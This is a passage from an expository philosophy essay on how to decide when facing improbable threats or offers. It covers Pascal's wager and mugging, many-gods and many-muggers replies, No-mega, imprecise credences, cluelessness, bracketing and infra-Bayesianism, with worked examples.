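A powerful agent might also not care what the chooser does. Suppose only 1 per cent of powerful agents would treat people who refuse and people who comply differently. The other 99 per cent, whether they harm everybody or nobody, add the same amount to p as to q, so they don't affect the comparison. With H at 1 billion, the chooser should now comply only if more than 75 per cent of the agents who do care would punish refusal. With H at 1 trillion, that figure falls to 50.025 per cent. Doubt about whether the agent cares therefore raises the required percentage much less when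 the threatened harm is vast.

### A god who rewards unbelief

The idea that opposite possibilities cancel comes from an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of God's infinite reward makes belief the better bet. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, reports that Diderot and Voltaire objected in the mid-eighteenth century that there is more than one god to bet on. Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way".

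Duncan points out in the 2018 chapter *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that a second jealous god makes it harder to choose a religion but does not help the unbeliever, who still misses every reward. A generous god who saves everyone helps only a little, because an unbeliever wins only if that god exists, while a believer also wins if their own god does.

One objection to Pascal's wager supposes a god who saves unbelievers and turns believers away. According to Duncan, Jeff Jordan, a philosopher who defends the wager, traces the first use of such a god against Pascal to Leslie Stephen in 1898. David Hume had earlier remarked, though not about the wager, that a god who took offence at human folly would favour only philosophical sceptics. Yudkowsky's version, "Professor God", admits only atheists to heaven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention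 a more exact reversal, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards them for not doing so.

If the rewards are infinite, a god who rewards unbelief blocks Pascal's argument however unlikely he is, because belief and unbelief then both have infinite expected utility. Duncan thinks this objection is too easy. He imagines drawing a marble from an urn of a million, only one of which is white. One lottery ticket wins if the marble is black, and another wins if it is white. Anyone offered a choice between the two tickets for free should take the first. But if the prize has infinite utility, both tickets have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expected utilities gives no reason to prefer the first.

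Duncan therefore gives salvation a finite utility H, which we can make as large as we like. Let p_C be the probability of a god who saves only Christians and p_S the probability of one who saves only sceptics. Christian belief is then better when:

p_C − p_S > f/H

Here f is the net worldly advantage of not believing. This is the direction formula with both sides divided by H. Since H is enormous, f/H is practically zero, so Christian belief is the better bet if p_C is even slightly larger than p_S.

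Duncan denies that anyone can show that it is. The Christians' god has the support of scripture, which Duncan considers very weak evidence, and the sceptics' god has none. But both gods deny people salvation for innocent beliefs, which seems unjust, so neither is at all likely to exist if God is morally perfect. The sceptics' god is a little less unjust, because he rewards people for withholding belief when they lack enough evidence, while the Christians' god provides too little evidence and then excludes people who respond to it properly. This difference may make up for the lack of scripture. Duncan concludes that people can't estimate probabilities finely enough to say which god is slightly more likely, and that the wager favours neither option.

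This doesn't show that the two gods cancel. If p_C and p_S are equal, the choice depends only on worldly consequences, and the unbeliever can carry on as before. Jackson and Rogers similarly say of infinite rewards that finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones balance. But someone who can't tell which probability is larger hasn't shown that they are equal. *Pascal’s Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* says that atheists typically think they have no more reason, "or at any rate, hardly any more", to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternatives. If H is large enough, "hardly any more" would make belief the better bet.

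Defenders of the wager have tried to exclude the rival gods instead. Pasternack lists some of the stranger gods critics have proposed, including one who wants people to step on every third crack in the pavement and one who rewards only people who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. Jordan would ignore gods that no living religious tradition supports. Pasternack objects that science later refuted many traditional beliefs, such as the belief that demons spread disease, and that an unbeliever has little reason to defer to tradition.

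Pasternack prefers tests that don't depend on theology. One is that a god must treat people alike if they make the same choice. This excludes tricksters such as the Norse god Loki, who might save one worshipper and reject another on a whim, but tricksters were never much of a threat to the wager. If Loki's whims don't depend on what people choose, he adds equally to the prospects of believers and unbelievers, so with finite stakes he doesn't affect which choice is better, even without the test. The sceptics' god passes the test because he turns every believer away.

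### The many-muggers reply

Cargile (1966), in *Pascal's Wager*, restated Pascal's argument to avoid some of the objections to it. Hiller and Hasan (online 2023, in print 2025) refer to that paper when they introduce a similar reply to Bostrom's mugger, which they call the "many muggers" response.

In their dialogue, a stranger interrupts as Pascal is reaching for his wallet. The stranger says that if Pascal turns down the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, one of the mugger's companions might give him just as many for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he can't dismiss it, because he has been telling Pascal that anything possible has a probability above zero.

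We can adapt the direction formula to offers. Let R be the reward, r its probability if Pascal hands over the wallet and s its probability if he keeps it. Handing it over is better only when:

(r − s)R > c

In Bostrom's story the wallet is worth one happy day, R is 10¹⁸ days and r is 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal should therefore keep the wallet if s is at least 99 per cent of r, so a reward for refusing can be slightly less likely than the mugger's repayment. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much and Pascal's credences stay the same, s has to be at least 99.999 per cent of r.

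Hiller and Hasan think the mugger tricks Pascal by controlling which possibilities he considers. They call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" if the chooser has included it in the calculation, either individually or as one of a series. When the mugger describes a remote reward for paying, that possibility becomes salient, but Pascal doesn't notice the equally remote rewards for refusing. He should correct this by pairing the possibility he has noticed with an unnoticed one that has the same probability and value but follows from the opposite choice. If the mugger describes a whole series of possibilities, as he does when he introduces his boss, Pascal needs a second series with a matching possibility for each one in the first.

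They give the example of a wallet that might grow wings. It is more likely to fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over than if he keeps it, so his choice affects the probability of this event. But if he keeps the wallet, it might fly into his own sink, and as far as he can tell this is just as likely. The two possibilities cancel, although each depends on what he does.

This rule differs from ignoring every possibility below some probability threshold. Hiller and Hasan point out that driving a car has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better. These chances are unequal, so Pascal should count the difference, however small. He should also move away if the mugger is about to knock him out, because standing still makes the blow more likely at every instant when it might land, and no opposite possibility offsets that.

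Pairing might help even when neither option has an expected utility, as in de Blanc's proof. If every possibility has an exact partner, Pascal can subtract one from the other in each pair and get zero, without needing either total. But suppose each possible reward for refusing is 1 per cent less likely than its partner. The differences then add up to 1 per cent of the expected value of the boss's promises. That value grows without limit, so 1 per cent of it does too, and the original problem would return.

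Hiller and Hasan say their reply works against Balfour's mugger only where the risks he describes have equally likely opposites. They believe at least some do, but leave the argument for another occasion. The pint of beer seems a good candidate. Pascal can look up how many people may live in future, but he would learn only how much is at stake. His only reason to connect the pint with saving them is the mugger's word. Without it, he could as easily imagine that the brewery needs £2 of electricity to finish making the plague.

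### How exact the balance must be

Yudkowsky had considered this kind of reply in *Pascal's Mugging* and rejected it. He thought the many-gods objection dealt easily with Pascal's wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and we can say they cancel. But enormous finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, a chooser who calculates consistently will act on whatever tiny difference remains. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, any difference that a person could write out as a decimal would be large enough to decide the choice.

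Hiller and Hasan's stranger accepts that in some pairs, one possibility may in fact be more likely than the other. He says only that what Pascal knows gives him no reason to expect more from one side than from the other.

An example shows why that could be enough. Suppose there are two sealed crates and you know nothing about what is in either. They almost certainly differ in weight, but your evidence about each is the same, so your best estimates of their weights should be exactly equal. Credences in two possibilities can likewise be exactly equal if the evidence for each is the same, even if the facts differ.

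Suppose somebody tapes a coin to the left-hand crate while you watch. Your estimate of that crate's weight should go up by the weight of the coin. The difference wouldn't matter if you were deciding which crate to carry, but it would if a fortune depended on choosing the heavier one. Similarly, being roughly undecided isn't enough for someone facing a vast threat. To treat the opposite possibilities as cancelling, they must be confident that no evidence at all favours one over the other.

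The reply is therefore strongest when the chooser has only imagined the agent. Hiller and Hasan's mugger tells the reader that he may secretly be the next person they meet, so they should give that person their wallet in case a reward follows. The reader can also imagine being rewarded for keeping the wallet, and has no more evidence for one story than for the other. Roko's basilisk is a less clear case. Nobody has heard from it, but Roko did suggest a motive for punishing one group and not the other.

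### Whether the mugger's word is evidence

A mugger in the street has at least said which choice he will punish. Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about whether this should affect the decision. One asked why withholding the five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less likely. The reader said that, for all we know, typing "QWERTYUIOP" causes immense suffering in some world outside ours, yet nobody avoids typing it.

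Another reader answered that the mugger said so, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A further comment objected that this is true of people but may not apply to the mugger if he really has powers from outside our world, and that if he doesn't, he began the conversation with a lie. The reply was that the link between words and actions may be weaker for such a being than for humans, but we should still expect it to be positive. In the table above, a weak link is enough once H is large.

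We can work out how weak it may be. Suppose that before the mugger speaks, the chooser thinks a powerful agent is equally likely to punish refusal or compliance. The mugger then says, "Pay, or I will harm you." By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, the odds that he would punish refusal and not compliance are now:

P(says this | would punish refusal) / P(says this | would punish compliance)

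When H is 1 billion, the chooser should comply if this ratio is more than about 1.01. When H is 1 trillion, 1.00001 is enough. Cancellation justifies refusing only if the chooser believes that powerful agents tell this particular lie almost exactly as often as they tell the truth.

One reader suggested that the agent may be lying to test people. An agent that wanted to learn how gullible people are, or that disliked gullible people, could make the threat and then punish anyone who paid. But another reader noted that there is no obvious reason to torture people only if the chooser pays. An agent that wants five dollars has a motive to punish refusal, although it is strange that so powerful an agent would want five dollars. A chooser could reasonably lean either way, but it would be surprising if these motives balanced exactly.

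Hiller and Hasan also draw on their point that someone with such powers would hardly need a wallet. By Bayes' theorem:

P(powers | mugging) = P(mugging | powers) × P(powers) / P(mugging)

Here P(mugging) is the probability that the person would try to mug Pascal, whether or not he has powers. Because P(mugging | powers) is much smaller than P(mugging), the attempt lowers Pascal's credence in the powers. Hiller and Hasan conclude that the mugger's testimony should not make Pascal more confident that it is true, contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest. They also conclude that Pascal is no more likely to receive his happy days by paying than by refusing.

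The claim about testimony can be right even if the claim about paying is wrong. Suppose that before the mugging, Pascal gives a credence of one in a million to this person's having vast powers, and has no idea which choice they would punish. The mugging then makes the powers a thousand times less likely. But Pascal also thinks that nine in ten of the powerful agents who would make such a demand would mean it. His credences change as follows:

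| | Before the demand | After the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful, and would punish refusal | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Powerful, and would punish compliance | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Difference (p − q) | 0 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

After the mugging, Pascal is over 500 times less confident that the mugger is both powerful and sincere. But his credence in the opposite threat has fallen even further, so the two threats no longer cancel. If H is 1 billion, paying prevents an expected harm of 0.8, which is less than the 5 it costs. If H is 1 trillion, paying prevents an expected harm of 800, so it is worth the cost.

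Hiller and Hasan can reply that Pascal must also consider agents who have said nothing, since one of them might reward him for refusing. The mugging is no evidence that these agents lack the power to do so. But silent agents might equally reward him for paying. If these possible rewards cancel out, the mugger's statement still gives Pascal more reason to pay than to refuse.

If they favour refusing, Pascal has a reason to keep his wallet, but he probably won't welcome it, because a remote possibility still determines what he does. Suppose a reward of 10¹⁸ days is just 10⁻¹⁶ more probable if he refuses than if he pays. Refusing is then worth an extra 100 days in expectation, and Pascal should be willing to give up 100 wallets to avoid handing over this one.

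At the end of the dialogue, Pascal plans to return to the St Petersburg game, which pays ever larger prizes for ever longer runs of heads. He says that if he saw fifty heads in a row, he would be more worried that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation than excited about his winnings. He wonders whether, beyond some point, he would be just as likely to get the reward however the coins fell. This suggests that we learn little from rules and promises about sufficiently improbable events. But if a faulty simulation is equally likely to reward Pascal whether he wins or loses, it does not affect the comparison, just as Loki does not. Any remaining connection between the coins and the prize, however weak, would still count.

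The many-muggers reply therefore succeeds if the chooser thinks that what the mugger says carries no information about what he would do. Someone might believe this about a being from the Seventh Dimension, but it is harder to believe about an ordinary stranger who claims to have a hidden weapon. Most people do think such a stranger is more likely to harm them if they refuse than if they comply.

### No-mega

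A chooser can also be uncertain which behaviour a perfect predictor will reward. In counterfactual mugging, Omega pays $10,000 on heads to people who would hand over $100 on tails. A commenter on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* replied by proposing the equally trustworthy No-mega, which asks for nothing and offers no choice. No-mega works out whether the chooser would have paid if they had never met No-mega and Omega had asked them for $100. It gives them $10,000 if they would have refused and nothing if they would have paid.

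No-mega is a problem for UDT, because a policy of paying Omega can now lose $10,000 in a world where Omega never appears. It makes no difference to causal and evidential reasoners, who refuse to pay Omega anyway.

The commenter imagines a magic box marked with a probability, which we can call n. When the chooser opens it, No-mega comes out with probability n, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before opening the box, the chooser can commit to a policy. Paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 if Omega is in the box, so:

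EU(pay Omega) = (1 − n) × $4,950

EU(refuse Omega) = n × $10,000

Paying is better when 4,950(1 − n) > 10,000n, which means n < 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. A later commenter gives the threshold as 9/29, or about 0.310, but uses a payment of $1,000 instead of $100. For paying to be better, Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega, because No-mega always rewards people who would refuse, while Omega rewards people who would pay only when the coin lands heads. If the two beings are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475.

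Defenders of paying can answer that this kind of objection could reverse the verdict in any thought experiment, because we could always add another being. One commenter invents MetaOmega, who pays $10,000 if and only if No-mega would have paid nothing. We could also invent a being who rewards people for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. We could then learn nothing about UDT from any example. Omega is the only such being in Nesov's story, and if a story did include No-mega, UDT would take it into account and still recommend the best policy.

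That is a good defence of the thought experiment, but it is less helpful to people choosing a policy for their own lives, because nobody has told them which beings exist. One commenter doesn't expect to meet either being but can't rule out fallible human versions of both, and decides not to commit to either policy for now.

Another reply uses cancellation in Omega's favour. For every No-mega there could be an opposite being that pays $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. A commenter calls this being Metanomega and considers it about as likely as No-mega. Let w be the chooser's prior credence in meeting Omega, and n and m their credences in No-mega and Metanomega. Paying Omega is the better policy when:

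$4,950w + $10,000(m − n) > 0

If m and n are equal, they drop out and the chooser should pay. Because the rewards are modest, paying is still better as long as n exceeds m by less than 0.495w, a margin that shrinks as Omega becomes less likely. Suppose w is 0.01, n is 0.1 and m is 0.095. Someone who pays then gains $49.50 on average from Omega but loses $50 from the difference between n and m, so refusing is slightly better. If No-mega and Metanomega offered a billion dollars each, the chooser would have to know far more precisely how likely each one is, and knowing that they are "about as likely" would no longer be enough.

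One could also argue that No-mega is the more complex hypothesis. A description of No-mega has to say how it works out people's response to Omega, so it includes much of a description of Omega and adds to it. Under Solomonoff induction, two extra bits would make No-mega a quarter as likely as Omega. In the magic box, n would then be 0.2, and paying would be the better policy.

This reply is stronger than the appeal to Metanomega, because it gives a reason to favour one side and the threshold is easy to meet. But it doesn't account for a being that rewards people who never give money away for nothing. Such a being would also reward those who refuse Omega, and we could describe it without mentioning Omega. Complexity is also a poor defence against very large rewards, as in Pascal's mugging.

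The most natural reply is that the chooser has met Omega. One commenter says that after this meeting, the probability that Omega exists is about 1, while No-mega is still almost certainly imaginary. A mugger's victim would reason the same way about the mugger and his imaginary rivals, since only the mugger is present.

But someone who follows UDT can't use the meeting in this way, because their prior credences still include worlds where No-mega exists. If seeing Omega were a reason to leave out No-mega, seeing tails would be a reason to leave out heads, and paying would only lose $100. Another commenter replies that seeing Omega is much more likely than seeing Omega while No-mega watches. That is true, but No-mega doesn't have to be watching. It can reward people who never meet Omega, based on what they would have done if they had. For this reason, one commenter gave up an argument that counted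 only the worlds where Omega exists.

A chooser who follows UDT can still take testimony into account. One possible policy is to pay strangers who make this threat, and its expected value depends on how many of those strangers would carry it out. Testimony therefore affects the decision about a mugger in much the same way under UDT as under CDT or EDT. But it can't remove No-mega from the calculation, because No-mega responds to the policy whether or not anyone has spoken to the chooser.

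If the chooser's prior includes Omega's existence but not the result of the toss, paying is worth $4,950 again. If the prior includes neither, the value of paying depends on how likely No-mega is. A chooser who has never met either being and can't say whether n is nearer to 0.1 or 0.5 can't apply the test from the magic box.

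## Choosing when no probability can be given to the threat's direction

Someone who says that a powerful agent is "as likely to punish compliance as refusal" might know that the chances are equal, perhaps because the agent tosses a fair coin in front of them to decide which choice to punish. Or they might have no evidence either way, and say "fifty-fifty" because no other number seems better. The direction formula compares the chance of harm after refusing with the chance after complying, so if they enter 0.5 in both cases, they get the same advice.

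When people bet, they often treat these two states of mind differently. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) discusses a well-known example with two urns, each containing red balls and balls of one other colour. In the first urn exactly half the balls are red, and in the second the proportion is unknown. A player wins $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. A single credence can't explain this preference, because the player has no more reason to expect one colour than the other from the second urn. That suggests a credence of 0.5 in each colour, which makes a bet on either urn worth $50.

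### The principle of indifference

The usual argument for 0.5 relies on the principle of indifference, that you should give mutually exclusive possibilities equal credence if your evidence doesn't favour any of them. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of a coin you know nothing about except that someone is about to toss it. You don't know that it is fair, but any credence in heads other than one half would seem arbitrary.

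But the answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", your credence in red should be 1/2. If they are red and nine other colours, it should be 1/10.

A threat raises the same problem. If we divide powerful agents into those that punish refusal and those that punish compliance, each gets 0.5. But we could instead divide them by motive into those that punish refusal because they want money, those that punish compliance because they dislike gullible people, and those that punish compliance because they dislike cowards. With equal credence in each motive, the chance that the agent punishes refusal is 1/3. If we replace the dislike of cowards with a desire for obedience, which would lead the agent to punish refusal, the chance is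 2/3. Suppose complying costs 5, and the harm multiplied by the chance that the agent can inflict it is 1,000. Complying is then about 338 worse than refusing on the first list of motives and about 328 better on the second.

Many philosophers have abandoned the principle because of such examples. Greaves thinks they go too far. To learn from a medical trial how confident to be in a drug, we need a prior credence, and the standard choice is a "flat" prior that favours no result. A patient who rejected all reasoning of this kind would have no grounds for believing a doctor's estimate that they are ill. Greaves concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true, though she admits that nobody knows how to state it. The philosopher Roger White argues that the fault lies with people who are too quick to call their evidence symmetric, rather than with the principle.

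### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves discusses the principle to answer a worry about ordinary acts. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. This affects which children they conceive, and therefore everything those children go on to do. The philosopher James Lenman argued that this leaves us with no idea whether such acts do good overall.

The good and bad effects almost certainly don't cancel out in the long run. If many independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, their total tends to move away from zero roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. According to Greaves, their expected values do cancel. For any story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly matching, equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. She calls this simple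 cluelessness, and thinks it is harmless because the principle of indifference applies to it.

In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act would have much better unforeseen effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and that change could matter more than the lives saved directly. But the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Greaves says no plausible principle requires a credence of 0.5 whenever the arguments on each side are inconclusive.

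Threats from agents we have only imagined resemble the simple case, because we can swap "refuse" and "comply" throughout the story and get an equally plausible story.

A mugger who has spoken is closer to the complex case. His words suggest that he would punish refusal, but his supposed powers are a reason to suspect a test. Swapping "refuse" and "comply" would change the threat he made, so the two options are not symmetrical. We also have no record of how often such beings keep their word or set tests. An ordinary robber with a knife fits neither case, because we know a good deal about what robbers want.

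*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Even imagined agents may be less symmetric than they look. On further thought, you might decide that agents have more reasons to want obedience than defiance, which would give you a reason to favour one direction even though nobody had threatened you.

### Imprecise credence

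If no single probability is justified, the chooser could have an imprecise credence, which is a state of belief represented by a set of probabilities. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) gives the philosopher James Joyce's reason for allowing such credences: our beliefs should be no more definite than our evidence. The chooser holds an opinion only if it is true on every probability in the set. When they learn something, they revise each probability by Bayes' theorem.

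In the urn example, a player could have a credence of exactly 0.5 in red for the first urn and a range of credences from 0 to 1 for the second, so the two states of mind are no longer the same.

For a threat, let d again be the chance that a powerful agent does what it says and punishes refusal. With a cost of 5 and a weighted harm of 1,000:

EU(refuse) = −1,000d

EU(comply) = −5 − 1,000(1 − d)

Suppose the chooser's evidence rules out values of d below 0.4 or above 0.6 but doesn't favour any value in between:

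| | d = 0.4 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −400 | −500 | −600 |
| Comply | −605 | −505 | −405 |
| Advantage of complying | −205 | −5 | +195 |

The advantage of complying runs from −205 to +195, so the chooser can't say that either act is better.

A chooser can still make some decisions when the probability is imprecise. For a robber with a knife, it might lie between 0.95 and 0.99. Complying is then better by at least 895 throughout that range, so the chooser should hand over the wallet.

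### What the decision rules recommend

A chooser with an imprecise credence needs a rule for cases where the probabilities in the set favour different acts. The most permissive rule, which Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) call maximality in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, permits an act unless another act is better on every probability in the set. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an act only if it is best on at least one of the probabilities. In the example, both rules allow the chooser to comply or refuse.

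This gives the chooser some protection against improbable threats with enormous stakes. If the agent threatens something a thousand times worse, the advantage of complying ranges from −200,005 to +199,995, and refusing is still permissible. A chooser with a single credence of 0.51 would have to comply. But the permissive rules also allow complying, even if the agent raises its demand from 5 to 199,000.

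Greaves considers two other rules. On the first, an act is permissible only if no other act is better on any of the probabilities, so no act is permissible. The second gives a definite verdict only where all the probabilities agree, so it is indeterminate whether refusing is permissible. Greaves thinks the second rule best explains why people find such decisions uncomfortable. If both acts were permissible, the chooser could just pick one, as could Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good meals. She also points out that people choose jobs and degree courses on evidence just as hard to weigh, and most aren't paralysed.

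Another approach is to choose the option whose worst expected value is higher. That value is −600 for refusing and −605 for complying, so this rule favours refusing. But if the chooser could rule out only the values of d between 0.4 and 0.45, the worst value for complying would be −555, and the rule would favour complying.

We can see why by letting the range run from a to b. Complying has the better worst case when:

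5 + 1,000(1 − a) < 1,000b

This simplifies to a + b > 1.005, so the midpoint of the range must be above 0.5025. A chooser with a single credence should comply when that credence is above the same figure. For these two acts, then, the worst-case rule gives the same advice as replacing the range with its midpoint. It also has the same weakness when the stakes are high, because a tiny shift in the midpoint can reverse the advice.

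Under the worst-case rule, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to comply is better than either complying or refusing outright, provided the agent can't foresee the result. The coin toss has an expected value of −502.5 whatever d is, while the worst case is −605 for complying and −600 for refusing. But a threatener could punish people who choose at random, as Nozick's predictor does. Even without such a penalty, the chooser may not stick to the plan. If the coin lands on "comply", they can compare the two worst cases again and refuse after all, because −600 is better than −605.

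### The small-improvement test

The permissive rules allow either act when the options are exactly tied and also when the comparison is imprecise. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two cases. If d is exactly 0.5025, complying and refusing are both worth −502.5, so complying becomes better if the agent reduces its demand by 1.

When d runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the same reduction leaves the advantage of complying between −204 and +196. Even if the agent paid the chooser 100 to comply, the range would be −100 to +300, and either act would still be permissible. Only a payment above 200 would make complying better for every probability in that range. Kollin and colleagues quote the philosopher Brian Hedden, who explains that a small extra reason may not settle such a comparison because "there was no tie to be broken."

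People can use this test on their own beliefs. Suppose someone says a threat's direction is fifty-fifty, so only the price of complying matters, but they wouldn't comply even if the agent offered them a dollar. Their credence probably isn't exactly 0.5, because if the agent were tossing a fair coin in front of them to choose whom to punish, they should be happy to take the dollar.

### Elga's argument for sharp credences

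Adam Elga argued in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010) that rational people don't have imprecise credences. He imagines someone offered two bets on a hypothesis H, one straight after the other. The first bet loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

Suppose the person's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet then has an expected value between −$5 and +$12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and +$10. The permissive rules allow the person to refuse each bet when it is considered separately, so the person may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. This can't happen to someone with a single credence, because the two expected values always add up to $5, so at least one bet must look worth taking. Elga thinks no plausible decision rule for imprecise credences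 avoids the problem.

Defenders of imprecise credences can say that the person should choose between plans. Kollin and colleagues discuss a similar case in which someone owns A and may swap it for B, which is neither better nor worse, and then swap B for a slightly damaged A. Each swap is permissible on its own, but making both is a pointless loss. Kollin and colleagues adopt Wlodek Rabinowicz's "wise choice" approach, which says that a person shouldn't follow a plan that is worse than another plan they would have no reason to abandon. Someone who has swapped A for B should therefore keep B. By the same reasoning, someone who has refused Elga's first bet should accept the second.

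The drawback of this reply is that its advice about the second bet depends on a bet that is no longer available. If the person cares only about money, it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should matter. Kollin and colleagues accept this as a minor departure from the principle that people should consider only the future. Updateless decision theory departs from it much further, since it recommends paying Omega after the coin has landed tails.

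Another reply is that each refusal is rational even though the sequence of refusals is not. Some causal theorists say the same about the buyer who pays to avoid a bad purchase. A third reply is that Elga's argument is about action, not belief. Kollin and colleagues answer a related criticism by saying that intuitions about decision rules shouldn't determine how we describe what someone believes.

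Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which number between 0.4 and 0.6 the chooser should adopt. A person could pick one, and Greaves admits that this may be the correct response. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that indeterminate beliefs are a workable alternative. When the threat is large, a chooser who picks an exact probability arbitrarily may also be deciding arbitrarily whether to comply.

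### Possibilities nobody has thought of

It is also unclear how wide the range should be. Kollin and colleagues argue that it should often be very wide, because people know there are relevant possibilities they haven't thought of. We can group these under a single "catchall" hypothesis, but there is no principled way to decide how probable it is. For a threat, the catchall would include every motive a powerful agent might have that no one has imagined.

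In the extreme case, the chooser knows nothing about the direction, so d can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The worst outcome is then −1,000 for refusing and −1,005 for complying, so refusing is better under the worst-case rule. This holds however large the harm is, because in the worst case for either act the agent is certain to punish it, and complying loses a further 5. Unlike the cancellation argument, this result doesn't require the two directions to be equally likely.

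But it requires complete ignorance. If the weighted harm is 1,000,000, the worst-case rule favours complying as soon as the chooser is sure that more than one in 200,000 powerful agents do what they say, but can't rule out that all of them do.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) objects that no sharp line separates the probabilities that belong in the range from those that don't. If plausibility fades gradually, a verdict can depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Even under the permissive rules, a chooser whose range is 0.502 to 0.6 may refuse the original demand, while one whose range is 0.503 to 0.6 must comply.

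Vinding's essay shared second prize in a competition for critiques of cluelessness. The competition drew 76 entries, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The winner, Elliott Thornley, challenged the argument from unawareness by considering third options and mixtures of options. Tossing a coin to decide whether to comply is one such mixture.

### Bracketing

Instead of trying to narrow the range, we could leave out the effects we can't assess. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing, and illustrate it with a simplified version of a case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which benefits one child by 10, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which benefits another child by 1. Future generations will have 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out. Suppose the chance that they run out is 0.3 if the donor supports Make-A-Wish,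 but could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor supports the malaria charity, because of its effects on population:

EU(Make-A-Wish) = 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6

EU(malaria charity) = between −60 and 30

Maximality permits either donation. The expected value for future generations is 5 if the donor supports Make-A-Wish, and between −70 and 20 if the donor supports the malaria charity. The donor can't tell which would be better for them, so bracketing leaves them out. The remaining benefit is 10 from the malaria charity and 1 from Make-A-Wish, so the donor should support the malaria charity. Kollin and colleagues start the probability range at 0.3 instead of 0.2, but then the malaria charity could never be better for future generations, and the comparison would be clear.

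The same method gives a simple reason to refuse a mugger who threatens other people. It is unclear which act would be better for the possible victims, so the method leaves them out of the comparison. Refusing is then better, because the chooser loses 5 by complying. The two directions don't have to be equally likely, and the answer is the same if the range is 0.45 to 0.6 or the threat is a million times larger. If a robber threatened a bystander, complying would be clearly better for the bystander, so the bystander would stay in the comparison.

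Bracketing is harder to apply when the threatened harm would fall on the chooser, because the same person would both pay and suffer the harm. Kollin and colleagues suggest that we could divide lives into short episodes, or consider regions of space and time instead of people. The chooser who pays today would then count separately from the chooser who may suffer tomorrow, and bracketing would again favour refusing. But this makes the answer depend on how we divide up a life, and it doesn't help if the harm would come at the same moment as the payment.

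There are two ways to bracket. The bottom-up method leaves out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. This can lead to a choice that is worse overall whatever happens. In the following case, adapted from Kollin and colleagues, nobody has any idea how likely the event is:

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
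| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

B gives the three people a total of 20 and A gives them 11, whether or not the event happens. But either option might turn out better for Ben, and the same is true for Cara, so the bottom-up method leaves them both out. It compares the options for Ann alone and selects A.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down method, which uses the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the method selects B. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a 2026 essay, defends the bottom-up method as person-centred and argues that this objection is ill-motivated. Defenders of the bottom-up method have to accept A even though B would certainly do more good in total.

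Both methods can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because different people drop out of each comparison. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time might give something up for nothing. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by applying wise choice first. They rule out plans that are worse when nobody is left out of the comparison, then use bracketing to choose among the rest. They concede that their method may not always recommend gathering information when it should, which is a drawback for someone facing a threat, who might be able to find out which choice the agent punishes.

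### Infra-Bayesianism

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel have built a general theory, infra-Bayesianism, around the worst-case rule. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, when the true environment isn't among the program's hypotheses. A program that applies the theory uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and sets of probabilities elsewhere. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

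The theory also changes how the program learns. When an observation rules out some course of events, the program keeps a record of what its policy would have earned there. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan. If the chooser whose coin has landed on "comply" still counts what would have happened had it landed on "refuse", complying completes a plan worth −502.5 whatever the probability. Switching to refusal would mean refusing however the coin landed, with a worst case of −600, so they comply. Like updateless decision theory, the theory gives weight to events that the chooser knows didn't happen.

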